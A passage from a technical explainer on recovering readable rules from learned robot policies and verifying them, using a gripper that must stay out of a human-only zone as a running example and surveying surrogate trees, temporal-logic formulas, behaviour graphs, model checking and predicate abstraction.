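| Wall ahead | turn | 0.58 |
| Wall on the left | turn right | 0.88 |
| Goal on the right | turn right | 1.00 |
| Lava ahead and diagonally ahead to the right | turn right | 0.85 |
| Lava ahead, nothing diagonally ahead to the right, nothing on the left | turn right | 0.69 |

The rule that the agent turns away from lava holds in 99 per cent of cases. In the other 1 per cent, the agent went forward into the lava. Someone who read the rule without this figure would conclude that the agent always turns away. The rule about walls is much weaker. Some runs ended only because the agent got stuck and used up its steps, and these runs may account for many of the times it pushed against a wall.

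The rules predicted "turn" or "forward" correctly in 80 per cent of decisions, but always predicting "forward" might have been about as accurate. McCarthy and colleagues also report an F1-score of 62 per cent. If this score is for turns, it combines the share of turns the rules caught with the share of their predicted turns that were real. Together with the accuracy, it would then imply that 16 to 36 per cent of all decisions were turns, so always predicting "forward" would have been right 64 to 84 per cent of the time. For left against right, the accuracy was 84 per cent and the F1-score 83 per cent. McCarthy and colleagues do not describe a separate test set for the rules, so the rules could match the policy less closely in new grids.

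The summary did not reduce the agent's performance, because the network still chose the actions. McCarthy and colleagues preferred a summary for this reason, noting that earlier attempts to turn policies into trees or programs had reduced performance. A summary instead loses some fidelity to the network's behaviour.

Some disagreements between rules and policy do no harm. At (4,4) in the example, east and south both lead to the target in four moves, so a rule that gives "south" where the policy goes east loses fidelity even though its move is just as good. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) describes a rule learner that accepts several equally good actions per state. For a grid with muddy patches, it reduced the policy to two main rules, "go to the right-hand edge" and then "go up to the goal". These rules left out what the policy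 did in the mud and performed less well, and a second stage had to refine them. Such a summary first drops exceptions confined to a few cells, like the fault at (2,2).

### Temporal-logic formulas from whole runs

Trees and Boolean rules describe single decisions. *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026) infers formulas about whole runs, using a method called TLNET. TLNET looks for a formula with two parts, a task under the operator F (eventually) and a constraint under G (always), so an engineer can compare the result directly with F g and G ¬z.

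TLNET starts from a list of predicates about distances, such as "the block is at the target". It compares 500 runs of the learned policy with 500 runs of a robot that moves at random, searching for a formula that holds in the policy's runs but not in the random ones. It first discards predicates true equally often in both groups. A small network then learns a weight for each remaining predicate, and a final stage removes the smallest weights one at a time until a short formula is left. In the published experiments, this took two to three minutes per policy.

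Yuasa and colleagues tested the method on seven policies in three simulated settings. The formulas distinguished the policy's runs from random runs with an accuracy between 0.87 and 0.99. For a wheeled robot that must reach a goal while another robot chases it, the most common formula was "eventually reach the goal, and always stay clear of the chaser", which is correct. TLNET produced it in 7 of 10 training attempts. For one of the policies in a capture-the-flag game, agreement between repeated attempts was as low as 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an engineer should run the method several times before relying on one formula.

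The accuracy does not show which action the policy picks in a given state, so it does not measure fidelity as defined here. It also does not show whether a formula is complete. In one task a simulated arm had to push a block to a target without touching an obstacle. TLNET's formula reached an accuracy of 0.99 but left out the obstacle, probably because the gripper rarely touched it in the sampled runs. A simpler method based on decision trees reached the same accuracy with a formula that appears to contain the obstacle constraint but nothing else about the task.

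In the example cell, the method could seriously mislead the engineer by returning the requirement itself, word for word, for a policy that violates it. The probability that a sample of 500 runs contains no slip is (1 − 1/2,000)^500, or about 0.78. Robots that move at random often enter the zone, so in such a sample "eventually the part is in place, and always the gripper is outside the zone" perfectly separates the policy's runs from the random ones. Even if the sample included one slip, only one run in 500 would contradict the formula.

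TLNET's margin calculation adds to this. To make the formula trainable, Yuasa and colleagues replaced the usual minimum over the run with an average weighted towards low values. With their settings, a run of 100 steps with a margin of +0.5 in 99 steps and −0.5 in one step would score about +0.43, although the minimum is −0.5. A brief entry into the zone could therefore count as compliance. The engineer can avoid this by dropping the weights after training and evaluating the formula with the usual minimum.

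### Behaviour graphs and the probability of an event

Unlike the models described so far, a behaviour graph records what happens after an action. Its nodes are simplified states, and its edges show which action the robot took in a state and how often each next state followed.

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) is an early example of answering questions about a robot from its observed behaviour. As McCarthy and colleagues describe it, a user asks about an action, and the system uses predicates to describe, in everyday language, the states in which the robot would take it. In the example cell, if a user asked "When do you go north?", the system would find the states (1,1) and (1,2) in a log of normal runs and might answer "when the gripper is in column 1 and below row 3".

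Such an answer covers one action at a time. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, used the graph to calculate where a robot is likely to end up. They built it by counting the policy's actions in each state and the states that followed. If the policy picked action a in 30 of 40 visits to state s, then P(a | s) is 0.75. P(s′ | s, a) is the share of those 30 times that s′ was the next state. This method needs no access to the network, and each probability can be traced to specific observations.

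The engineer then names an event, which consists of a set of states and an action in them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call the event a desire, and they call the probability of reaching it the agent's intention. The calculation does not require the robot to want anything. For an event d, the intention in state s is

I(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

where a_d is the action that completes the event and the sum runs over all paths from s to a state in which that action would complete it. The probability of a path is the product of P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a) over its steps. This assumes that the next step depends only on the current state and not on how the robot got there.

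For the example, let the event be "east from (2,1) or (2,2)", which takes the gripper into the zone. The definition allows one action per event, so an entry from the north or the east side of the zone would need an event of its own. From (2,3), the only path to the event is the slip:

I(2,3) = P(east | (2,3)) × P((2,2) | (2,3), east) × P(east | (2,2)) = 1 × 1/2,000 × 1 = 0.0005

The value at (1,1) is also 0.0005, because every cycle passes through (2,3) once. The value is 0 at (3,3) and 1 at (2,2). If the engineer completes the graph by querying the network in the cells missing from the log, the value at (2,1) is also 1. The policy's move north from there looks harmless, but it leads to (2,2), where the policy goes east.

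In practice the figure of 0.0005 would be uncertain. If the engineer has seen one slip in 2,000 cycles, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 360. If the log contains no slips, the graph has no node for (2,2) and the calculation returns 0.

Two settings in the method can remove the value even when the slip is in the data. The algorithm works backwards from the event and stops when the probability it would pass on falls below a limit ε. With ε = 0.001, it would stop at (2,2), and (2,3) would keep the value 0. The user also sets a commitment threshold C, and the method attributes an intention to the robot only if the value reaches C. This threshold is useful for explaining what a robot is trying to do, since people easily read too much into a small probability. But an engineer checking for zone entries needs to see the small probabilities, and so should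 set ε well below the tolerable rate of entries and not apply C.

Merging cells distorts the result in a less obvious way. Suppose the engineer makes the graph smaller by treating (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2) as a single state, "west of the zone and below row 3". Over 2,000 cycles with one slip, the policy makes 4,001 decisions there, 4,000 of them north and one east. The graph no longer shows that the decision to go east followed the slip, and gives "east" a probability of 1/4,001 at every decision in the merged state. At about two decisions per visit, the chance of entering the zone from there comes out at roughly 0.0005. The calculated chance of entering the zone from (2,3) therefore falls to 1/2,000 × 0.0005, or 1 in 4 million, when the true chance is still 1 in 2,000. The error arises because the calculation assumes that only the current state matters, which is not true of the merged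 state.

Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, observes that the definition mixes the agent's choices with what the environment makes possible, so a low value can come from either. The 0.0005 at (2,3) comes entirely from the environment, because slips are rare, while the policy goes east from (2,2) every time. A robot that often landed in (2,2) but almost never went east from there could have the same value. Retraining would help in the first case, and in the second a better grip would help as well. Montese proposes comparing the intention with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to bring about the event. At (2,3) that would be close to 1, since the robot could go south and then east. This work is still in progress. Montese and colleagues have so far applied the graphs to recorded driving, where they also used them to identify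 undesirable behaviour such as ignoring a stop sign.

### Policies that are readable by construction

An engineer who can still replace the policy may prefer one built from readable parts, which removes the need to measure fidelity. Such a policy may score lower on the task.

*Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback on 26 planning problems, including stacking blocks and driving trucks along icy roads. A formula neural network is layered like an ordinary network, but each hidden unit computes AND or OR over yes-or-no inputs, so it amounts to a logical rule. The last layer adds up the weights of the true rules for each action and selects the action with the highest total.

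Putrich and colleagues trained these networks to imitate conventional ones, copying either the action the conventional network picked (classification) or the scores it gave to all actions (regression). They also compared two sets of inputs. One has a separate yes-or-no input for every value of every variable, while the other uses conditions from the formal description of the task, such as y ≤ 5.

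| Policy | Average conditions per rule | Goal reached | Failure state reached | Proved safe / proved unsafe / no verdict in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional network (teacher) | – | 83% | 6% | 4 / 1 / 21 |
| Classification, single values | 47 | 81% | 6% | 0 / 7 / 19 |
| Classification, task conditions | 6 | 82% | 5% | 1 / 11 / 14 |
| Regression, single values | 65 | 52% | 18% | 2 / 3 / 21 |
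| Regression, task conditions | 8 | 57% | 12% | 4 / 12 / 10 |

Making the policy readable lowered the share of goals reached by one percentage point with classification and task conditions, and by 26 points with regression. Using predicates from the task description as inputs shortened the rules from 47 conditions to 6. The averages somewhat overstate performance, because Putrich and colleagues trained several versions for each problem and picked one by its verification result first and its goal rate second.

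In one transport problem, the verifier proved that a student network trained by regression was safe, although its teacher was unsafe. This is useful if the student controls the robot, but it also means that the student's rules are not a reliable guide to the teacher. Even when a rule is short, the robot's action can be hard to predict, because it depends on the weighted sum of all the rules that are true at that moment, and the hidden layer had 128, 256 or 512 units.

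*ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-arm policy that uses a decision tree to select skills such as "open the microwave" or "close the microwave". The tree takes yes-or-no facts as input, but the robot has only a camera image. A language model therefore generates a list of concepts, such as "bread inside microwave", and a vision-language model labels the training images with them. A smaller network learns to assign each concept a value between 0 and 1. The tree compares these values with thresholds to select a skill, which a separate controller carries out.

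Wen and colleagues evaluated it on four tasks recorded with a real robot. Their completion rate is the share of an episode that passes before the first wrong choice of skill. A tree with a maximum depth of 7 and access to the current and previous steps reached 95 per cent for putting away fruit and snacks, 85 per cent for heating bread, 95 per cent for preparing a cola and 37 per cent for brewing coffee. A vision-language model that chose the skills directly reached 43, 68, 20 and 5 per cent on the same tasks, respectively.

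This does not show that a policy can be made readable without losing performance, because the vision-language model worked from a description of the task, while the tree had learned from expert choices of skill. A conventional network trained on the same choices would have been the right comparison, but Wen and colleagues did not include one. They did compare the tree with a linear model that used the same concepts. The linear model beat the tree on the fruit task, reaching 100 per cent, but did worse on the other three.

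In one case, the robot wrongly chose to open the microwave door again when the bread was already inside, because the value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, just under the tree's threshold of 0.578. When the researchers set the value to 1, the decision changed to closing the door. They could therefore trace the error to a single concept, but the tree did not show why the network's value for the image was too low. A readable rule about a human-only zone would likewise depend on the component that decides whether the gripper is in the zone.

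ConceptTree also works at a different level from the rules in the example. Carrying a part from (1,1) to (5,1) could be a single skill, which would appear in the tree as one decision. The skill's controller, which is not readable, would then determine the route past the zone.

### Choosing among the forms

The example cell is small enough for the engineer to query the network in all 18 cells and fit the 13-node tree, so there is no uncertainty about what the policy chooses. For a larger workspace, a VIPER-style tree is a reasonable choice if the engineer has the network, its action values and a simulator. Trees suit an automatic check because they give a definite action for every state. However, as they grow to match the policy more closely, they become hard for people to follow well before they are exact.

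A behaviour graph can be built from a log of states and actions even if the supplier will not release the network. It is the only one of these models that includes slips, so it is the natural one to search for sequences in which each step seems harmless. The graph should keep cells near the zone separate, even if that makes it larger.

Boolean rules are easier to discuss with the people who work at the cell. The engineer should publish each rule with its agreement figure and look up every recorded case in which the policy departed from the rule. In the lava grid, that search would have led directly to the unsafe moves. An inferred temporal-logic formula is best treated as a hypothesis about what the policy usually achieves, and tested on runs that were not used to infer it.

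These forms can complement each other. In the example, the tree shows that the policy goes east from (2,2), and the graph shows how the gripper gets there and how often. If the policy can be replaced and the robot has to finish its task, a formula neural network trained by classification looks more promising than one trained by regression, although the evidence comes from planning problems, not robot arms.

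## Checking the recovered rules, and the policy itself, against the requirement

The engineer now has a requirement, G ¬z (the gripper is never in the zone), and recovered models to test against it. The engineer might start with the 7-node tree fitted to the log of normal runs. Its rules send the gripper north everywhere in columns 1 to 4 below row 3. The example cell is small enough to run every check on the learned policy too, so we can easily see what a check on the rules misses.

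### Reading the rules and following them

In the easiest check, the engineer compares each rule with a list of the moves that enter the zone. A gripper in a permitted cell can enter only by going east from (2,1) or (2,2), south from (3,3), or west from (4,1) or (4,2). No rule in the 7-node tree prescribes any of these five moves, so that tree passes. The 13-node tree, which matches the policy in every permitted cell, fails because it contains the rule "if x = 2 and y = 2, go east".

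If this check passes, every permitted cell leads to another permitted cell. A run that starts in a permitted cell will therefore never enter the zone, provided each move ends where the rule specifies. A failure doesn't prove that the robot will enter the zone, because the faulty rule may apply only in a cell the robot never reaches.

Reachability analysis finds the cells the robot can reach. A program starts with the set of initial cells, adds every cell the robot can move to from a cell already in the set, and stops when it finds nothing new. If the robot starts at (1,1), follows the learned policy and never slips, the search visits the 9 cells of the normal run and the policy passes. If the search starts from all 18 permitted cells, it finds that the policy goes from (2,2) into the zone at (3,2). A run from (2,1) also enters the zone, because the policy moves the robot north to (2,2). The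 other 16 starting cells are safe.

The fault at (2,2) matters only if something can bring the gripper there, so the engineer has to model the slip. In the new model, "east" at (2,3) can move the gripper to either (3,3) or (2,2). The search from (1,1) now reaches the zone in five moves, through (1,2), (1,3), (2,3) and (2,2) to (3,2). This sequence is a counterexample that the engineer can replay in a simulator. The 7-node tree still passes, because its rules move the gripper back north from (2,2).

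A model can also be too pessimistic. If it allows any move east to end one cell to the south, the gripper could slip from (3,3) directly into (3,2). Every policy that carries parts east through (3,3) would then fail, including the expert rules, and retraining would not help. A search that treats each slip as either possible or impossible cannot distinguish this case from one where the policy makes a bad decision after a harmless slip.

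Listing states soon becomes impractical for a real arm. Adding ten possible speeds for each joint would turn the ten million combinations of joint angles into 10^14 states.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A constraint solver can search a large set of states without listing them. The usual kind, called an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), takes logical and arithmetic conditions and either returns values that satisfy all of them or proves that no such values exist. For moves east into the zone, the conditions are:

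- (x,y) is a permitted cell;
- the policy picks "east" at (x,y);
- (x+1,y) is in the zone.

For the learned policy, the solver returns x = 2 and y = 2. For the 7-node tree, it reports that no solution exists, which is a proof for all 18 cells. The engineer repeats the query for moves south and west. Trees are easy to translate into such conditions because each path from the first question to an answer is a short list of comparisons.

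Networks are harder to check, but many solvers can handle those built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Each unit adds two cases to consider, so a network with two hidden layers of 64 units has up to 2^128 combinations, although a good solver excludes most of them without trying them individually. Amir and colleagues ran this kind of single-step check when they used their verifier to look for sensor readings that led the wheeled robot into an obstacle.

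Bounded model checking extends the query to whole runs. The solver looks for a run of at most L moves that begins in a start state and ends in the zone. With the slip in the model, it finds none for L = 4 but finds the counterexample for L = 5, so a pass is valid only up to the chosen length. The conditions must also include a separate copy of the network for each decision, so the 128 units would produce 1,152 two-way cases over the 9 decisions of a normal run.

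### Adding probabilities

A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely a violation is. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the problem by a number of steps k and a tolerable probability p. The policy passes if, from every start state s,

Pr_s(F≤k fail) ≤ p

where "fail" means that the robot has reached an unsafe state. The model checker can work backwards from the zone. The probability is 1 inside the zone, and elsewhere it is the average of the probabilities in the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

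P_k(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × P_{k−1}(s′)

This gives 0.05 per cent from (1,1) for any k of at least 5, the same as the calculation on the behaviour graph. The policy therefore satisfies a limit of 0.1 per cent.

The result is only as accurate as the slip rate in the model. If the engineer took that rate from a log with one slip in 2,000 cycles, its confidence interval is wide, so the probability of entering the zone could be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.28 per cent. The engineer could not tell from the log whether the policy meets the limit.

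*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) presents a method that works with any network architecture, without translating the network into equations, provided the policy depends only on the current state. The paper also describes an earlier approach, which handles policies that choose actions at random by replacing the random choice with the most probable action. In the example, a policy that went north from (2,2) with 70 per cent probability and east with 30 per cent would pass under that earlier approach, although it would enter the zone after almost a third of all slips.

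The results for the example cell are as follows:

| Check | Model of the world | Rules of the 7-node tree | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move from each of the 18 permitted cells | no slips | pass | fail at (2,2) |
| All cells reachable from (1,1) | no slips | pass, 9 cells | pass, 9 cells |
| All cells reachable from (1,1) | slip possible at (2,3) | pass, 10 cells | fail after 5 moves |
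| Runs of up to 4 moves from (1,1) | slip possible at (2,3) | pass | pass |
| Probability of entering the zone from (1,1) | slip in 1 of 2,000 cycles | 0 | 0.05% |

### How far a pass on the rules carries over to the policy

The tree passes every check in the table, but the policy it describes fails three of them if the tolerable probability is zero. The tree's fidelity limits how much its risk can differ from the policy's.

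Let e be the share of decisions on which rules and policy disagree, measured on the policy's own runs of T decisions. Imagine that the rules and the policy each drive a copy of the robot from the same start, with the same slips at the same moments. Until the first disagreement, both copies are in the same cell. If a run contains no disagreement, then, both copies do exactly the same thing, and the policy enters the zone only if the rules do. The policy can do worse than the rules only in runs with at least one disagreement. Runs contain T × e disagreements on average, so the probability of at least one cannot be higher than that. It follows that

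P(policy enters the zone) ≤ P(rules enter the zone) + T × e

With T = 9, rules that never enter the zone and match 99 per cent of the policy's decisions still leave a risk of up to 9 per cent per cycle. Matching 99.99 per cent lowers that limit to 0.09 per cent, or nine cycles in 10,000. Longer runs need far higher fidelity. With 200 decisions per cycle, a fidelity of 99.9 per cent leaves a risk of up to 20 per cent.

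In the example, the tree and the policy disagree in 3 of 18,000 decisions, so T × e is 0.15 per cent, three times the true risk of 0.05 per cent. The limit is too high because all three disagreements occur in the same cycle. The engineer can get a tighter limit by counting the cycles that contain any disagreement, which here gives 1 in 2,000, equal to the true risk.

Agreement measured on other states does not give a valid limit. If a tree differs from the policy in only one of the 18 permitted cells, counting by cell would give an e of 1/18 and a risk of at most 50 per cent. But if that cell is (1,3), the tree and the policy disagree in every cycle, and the correct limit is 100 per cent.

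The engineer also has to estimate e from a finite number of runs. If the policy and the rules agree throughout n independent cycles, the true share of cycles with a disagreement is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 2,000 cycles that limit is 0.15 per cent. If the rules never send the robot into the zone, those cycles also contain no zone entries, and the absence of entries alone puts the same limit on the policy's risk. Logged agreement with a safe surrogate therefore gives no stronger statistical guarantee than counting zone entries in the same log.

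A surrogate is more useful when it fails the check than when it passes, because the engineer can then run the network on the suspicious state and see whether it makes the same mistake. A pass would carry over fully to the policy only if a solver proved that the rules and the policy agree in every state. For the 7-node tree, the solver would instead return (2,2), (4,1) or (4,2), where the two differ. This query requires the network to be written as conditions, and an engineer who has those can check the policy against the zone requirement directly.

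### Checking the network itself

Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) introduced policy predicate abstraction in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Instead of listing every state, the method groups states for which a set of predicates has the same truth values. It links group A to group B by an action if, in at least one state of A, the policy picks that action and the robot can end up in B. A solver checks each link separately, so each query contains only one decision of the network rather than a copy of the network for each step.

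The links include every move the policy can make, but they usually also form some sequences it cannot follow. If no sequence of links leads from the start to a group that contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe. If one does, it may be a false alarm.

In one example, the learned policy starts at (1,1) and moves without slips. The predicates x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2 divide the grid into four groups, and the south-eastern one contains the zone. An "east" link leads there from the south-western group because the policy goes east from (2,2). However, a move east from (1,1) ends at (2,1), outside the zone. The method finds the cells from which a move east would enter the zone, which are those in column 2 below row 3, and adds a predicate that separates column 2 from column 1.

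Another false alarm involves a path that the robot could physically follow but that the policy does not produce. The moves north, north, east, east and south would take the gripper from (1,1) to (3,3) and then into the zone at (3,2), but at (3,3) the policy goes east. The abstraction contains the "south" link only because it groups (3,3) with (5,3), where the policy goes south. Adding the predicate x < 5 separates the two cells.

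Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated these corrections. Their program starts with no predicates, looks for an unsafe sequence, tests whether it is real and, if not, adds predicates to exclude it. They proved that this loop, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, always ends in a proof of safety or a real counterexample if the number of states is finite. In the example without slips, it ends with a proof of safety for the start (1,1). With the slip in the model, adding predicates cannot remove the route through (2,2), because that route is real.

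The theorem does not say how long this takes. Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 policies for stacking blocks, sliding tiles and driving a truck over a bridge with limited capacity. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. Within 12 hours per policy, the method proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe, and it reached no verdict on the other 7. The table shows 15 of the 27, leaving out the policies that also took the cost of actions into account:

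| Task | 16 units per layer | 32 units per layer | 64 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | safe, 9 s | safe, 13 s | safe, 82 s |
| 6 blocks | safe, 4 min | safe, 5 min | safe, 1.6 h |
| 8 blocks | safe, 8.1 h | no verdict | no verdict |
| 8 sliding tiles | unsafe, 5 min | safe, 11.1 h | safe, 11.7 h |
| Truck | unsafe, 1 s | unsafe, 64 s | unsafe, 1 s |

The general-purpose model checker nuXmv did not prove any of the policies safe, but it found all six unsafe ones and was 10 to 20 times faster in three of those cases. The counterexamples all had at most four moves, which suits bounded model checking. Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit of their own method at around 80 predicates.

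A later paper from the same group reports that the networks for the sliding tiles and the truck never reached their goals. Two of the 14 proofs are therefore about policies that stay safe without doing their task, so the progress requirement F g must be checked separately.

Such a proof covers every start state the engineer specified, runs of any length, and every outcome the model allows. In the block and tile tasks, moves sometimes fail, and the method treats each failure as possible at any time. For the example cell, it would return "unsafe" whether the gripper slipped once in 2,000 cycles or once in 2 million. If the engineer changes the start states, the check has to run again.

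*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to probabilities. The extended method can decide whether the risk stays below a given limit, or compute lower and upper bounds on the risk. According to the abstract, it produced useful bounds where standard probabilistic model checkers were ineffective.

Such upper bounds avoid the error that merged cells caused in the behaviour graph, where averaging reduced the estimated risk at (2,3) to 1 in 4 million. A sound abstraction uses the worst cell in each group instead. If the engineer merges the four cells west of the zone and below row 3, the upper bound for a start at (1,1) is a correct but useless 100 per cent, because (2,2) is in the same group as the start. Separating column 1 from column 2 reduces the bound to 0.05 per cent.

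The choice of predicates determines how quickly the bounds or verdicts become useful, and explanations of single decisions may help in making that choice. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a solver to find which variables can change, within limits, without changing the network's action. In column 5 of the example, the policy goes south from rows 2, 3 and 4, so the row is irrelevant to the decision within that range. New predicates then use only the relevant variables. This sometimes made verification faster, but no version of the technique was consistently best.

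An engineer with a real robot arm will probably run into other limits first. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that policy predicate abstraction needs the network's weights and a formal model of the task. It also criticises the need to write the predicates by hand, but this criticism applies only to the original 2022 version, not to the version with the refinement loop. The 2023 implementation accepts only feed-forward ReLU networks and whole-number variables. Manganaris and colleagues report that most verification tools have similar restrictions and mostly cannot analyse transformers and diffusion models, which the best current robot policies use. A vision-language-action model that controls an arm from camera images therefore cannot yet be checked this way.

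For continuous motion, engineers can look for a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is, for example, negative at the start and positive in the zone, and that can never change from negative to positive while the policy is in control. Finding one proves that the robot stays out of the zone. Engineers usually train a second network as this function, but Manganaris and colleagues warn that training checks these conditions only on sampled runs. The function can violate them elsewhere, so newer methods use a solver to confirm the result.

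### Tree ensembles that copy a network

Another way to get a verdict is to replace the network with a model that is easier to check. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of 5 to 30 decision trees to imitate neural policies. Each action has its own trees, whose outputs add up to that action's score, and the ensemble picks the highest-scoring action.

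Policy predicate abstraction works with any form of policy, provided a solver can decide about each link. Jain and colleagues used Veritas, a solver made for tree ensembles. It can directly handle conditions that limit each variable separately, such as 2 ≤ x < 5, but not conditions such as y − x = 3. They therefore added trees that subtract a penalty from an action's score whenever such a condition is false. The penalty is as large as the whole range of possible scores, so the solver never accepts a state that breaks the condition.

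The benchmarks included stacking blocks, driving a truck, storing aircraft parts for a factory (based on an application at Airbus) and steering a wheeled robot. Verification with Veritas was at least ten times faster than with two general-purpose solvers, except on the smallest block problems. The ensembles were usually much faster to verify than the networks they copied. In several cases the method proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, while the check of the original network reached its 12-hour limit without a result. Results against nuXmv were mixed. In the aircraft-parts task, some of nuXmv's methods were faster when the policy could choose only among actions that were possible in the current state.

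In almost all the planning tasks, the ensembles matched their networks with a fidelity near 1.00 and reached the goal about as often. The aircraft-parts task was sometimes an exception. Jain and colleagues discarded policies that had already behaved unsafely in simulation, so the results do not show how often an ordinary imitation would pass.

The wheeled robot shows that a verdict on the copy may not hold for the original. Jain and colleagues took two of the networks that Amir and colleagues had trained, one with and one without a single-step collision fault. They asked whether the robot could ever drive into an obstacle that is K steps ahead at the start, which is a harder question than the original study asked. For the safe network, the checking time hardly changed with K because the method kept finding the same simple reason for safety. The other network was unsafe, but both ensembles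 trained to imitate it were safe because they turned in the last step before the obstacle, where the network drove forward.

Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, because nothing in the training encouraged the trees to behave differently from the network. The proof is useful only if the trees control the robot, as with the safe student of an unsafe teacher in Putrich and colleagues' transport problem.

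The proof also depends on the model of the robot's surroundings. The wheeled robot's sensor readings change in ways the method cannot represent exactly, so the model allows a wider range of readings than could occur. A proof of safety still holds for the real readings as long as the range includes all of them, but a counterexample may be one that could never happen.

Such ensembles are easier to verify than networks but still hard to read, since they can contain 30 trees, each up to 15 levels deep.

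### Checking a behaviour graph, then searching for what it missed

When the policy is too large for these proofs, an engineer can check a readable but incomplete graph and then search for violations outside it. A method published in 2025 does both. It groups logged states into nodes with readable descriptions and estimates from the log how often one node follows another. A separately trained network, the risk critic, predicts each node's future safety cost, and nodes with a high predicted cost count as unsafe. The model checker Storm then tests whether the policy is likely enough to reach its goal without passing through an unsafe node.

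When Storm finds a violation, the policy may still be safe, although the method treats the violation as proof that it is unsafe. A path through merged states can combine moves that the policy never makes in sequence, and the unsafe label is itself a prediction. The engineer should replay the path with the actual policy before concluding that the policy is unsafe.

If Storm finds nothing, the method runs the policy from the states with the highest estimated risk. It estimates how well the log covers each state by comparing the outputs of five networks trained on the log. The more the outputs differ, the less the log covers that state. If the log covers a state too well, the search changes the state in a direction that makes the policy's reward estimates less consistent, since such states are more likely to be new to the policy.

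In the example cell, a search that began at (2,3) might shift the gripper to (2,2), and the next decision would reveal the fault. It might also try (2,1), from which the policy also enters the zone. But no run from (1,1) can reach (2,1) under the slip model, so the engineer has to check separately whether the robot could reach a state generated by the search.

The method's developers tested it on two simulated navigation tasks and on insulin dosing for a simulated patient. Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task. With a budget of 100 runs, the guided search found 86 violations in one navigation task and 94 in the other. But the published algorithm counts any state as a violation if the risk critic's prediction exceeds a threshold, so some of these 180 cases may be false alarms in which the robot would not have hit anything.

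The graph's fidelity was low. Its nodes preserved the policy's action in about 83 per cent of cases in one navigation task, 51 per cent in the other and 37 per cent in the dosing task. If the 83 per cent figure also held for the policy's decisions, T × e would exceed 100 per cent after six decisions, and passing the check on the graph would put no upper bound on the policy's risk. When states were grouped more crudely, fidelity fell to between 25 and 60 per cent, and Storm found only two violations in one task and none in the others.

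The developers then added a component that overrode risky actions in the navigation tasks. The model checker, Storm, found no more violations, but the guided search still found 57 and 63. With Storm alone, the modified policies would have appeared safe.

A theorem guarantees that the method's probability of missing a violation is at most a chosen value δ. It assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the graph or begins in a node marked as high-risk, that the risk critic is nearly correct in every state, and that the five networks detect unfamiliar states with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In the example, a log without slips breaks the first assumption, because the unsafe run begins at (1,1), which nothing in the log marks as risky, and (2,2) has no node. The theorem also doesn't account for the limit of 100 runs, so a search could reach that limit before finding the gripper's route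 into the zone.

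## Comparing expert-written rules with recovered rules

Checking the learned policy against G ¬z shows only whether the gripper enters the zone. The four expert rules describe the whole carrying leg, and the engineer wrote them from knowledge of the task, not from the robot's behaviour. Comparing them with the recovered rules can therefore reveal decisions the engineer did not foresee, such as the move east from (2,2), and gaps in the expert rules, which do not cover (4,1) or (4,2).

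Expert-written and recovered rules can give the same actions but have different conditions. For example, the engineer might recover the rule "if x = 1 and y ≤ 2, go north" where the expert wrote "if x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2, go north". On the normal route both rules give the same actions, because the gripper goes north only in column 1. But the expert intended the rule to cover positions west of the zone and level with it. If a slip puts the gripper in column 2 while y ≤ 2, only the expert rule applies.

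### Similar wording and equal actions

A program can compare two rules by their wording or by the actions they lead to. A common measure of wording is Jaccard similarity,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of conditions in the two rules. It divides the number of shared conditions by the number of distinct conditions in both rules together, so identical rules score 1 and rules with nothing in common score 0. Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, counted two rules as a match if they scored at least 0.6.

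The table shows that threshold applied to the example cell. It includes the condition "carrying", which is always true there but would be necessary in a rule for the full task.

| Expert conditions | Recovered conditions | Jaccard similarity | Match? | Same action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carrying, x ≤ 2, y ≤ 2 | carrying, x ≤ 2, y ≤ 2, not at (2,2) | 3/4 | yes | in 3 of the 4 cells the expert rule covers |
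| carrying, x ≤ 2, y ≤ 2 | carrying, x ≤ 4, y ≤ 2 | 2/4 | no | in all 4 cells the expert rule covers |
| y ≤ 2 | not y ≥ 3 | 0 | no | everywhere |

The pair in the top row counts as a match, although the added condition marks the one cell from which the policy enters the zone. The recovered rule in the middle row, which comes from the 7-node tree, does not count as a match, but it gives the expert's action wherever the expert rule applies. The conditions in the bottom row are equivalent because grid rows are whole numbers, yet their similarity is 0.

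Conditions that are always true also raise the score. Without "carrying", the similarity in the top row would fall from 3/4 to 2/3.

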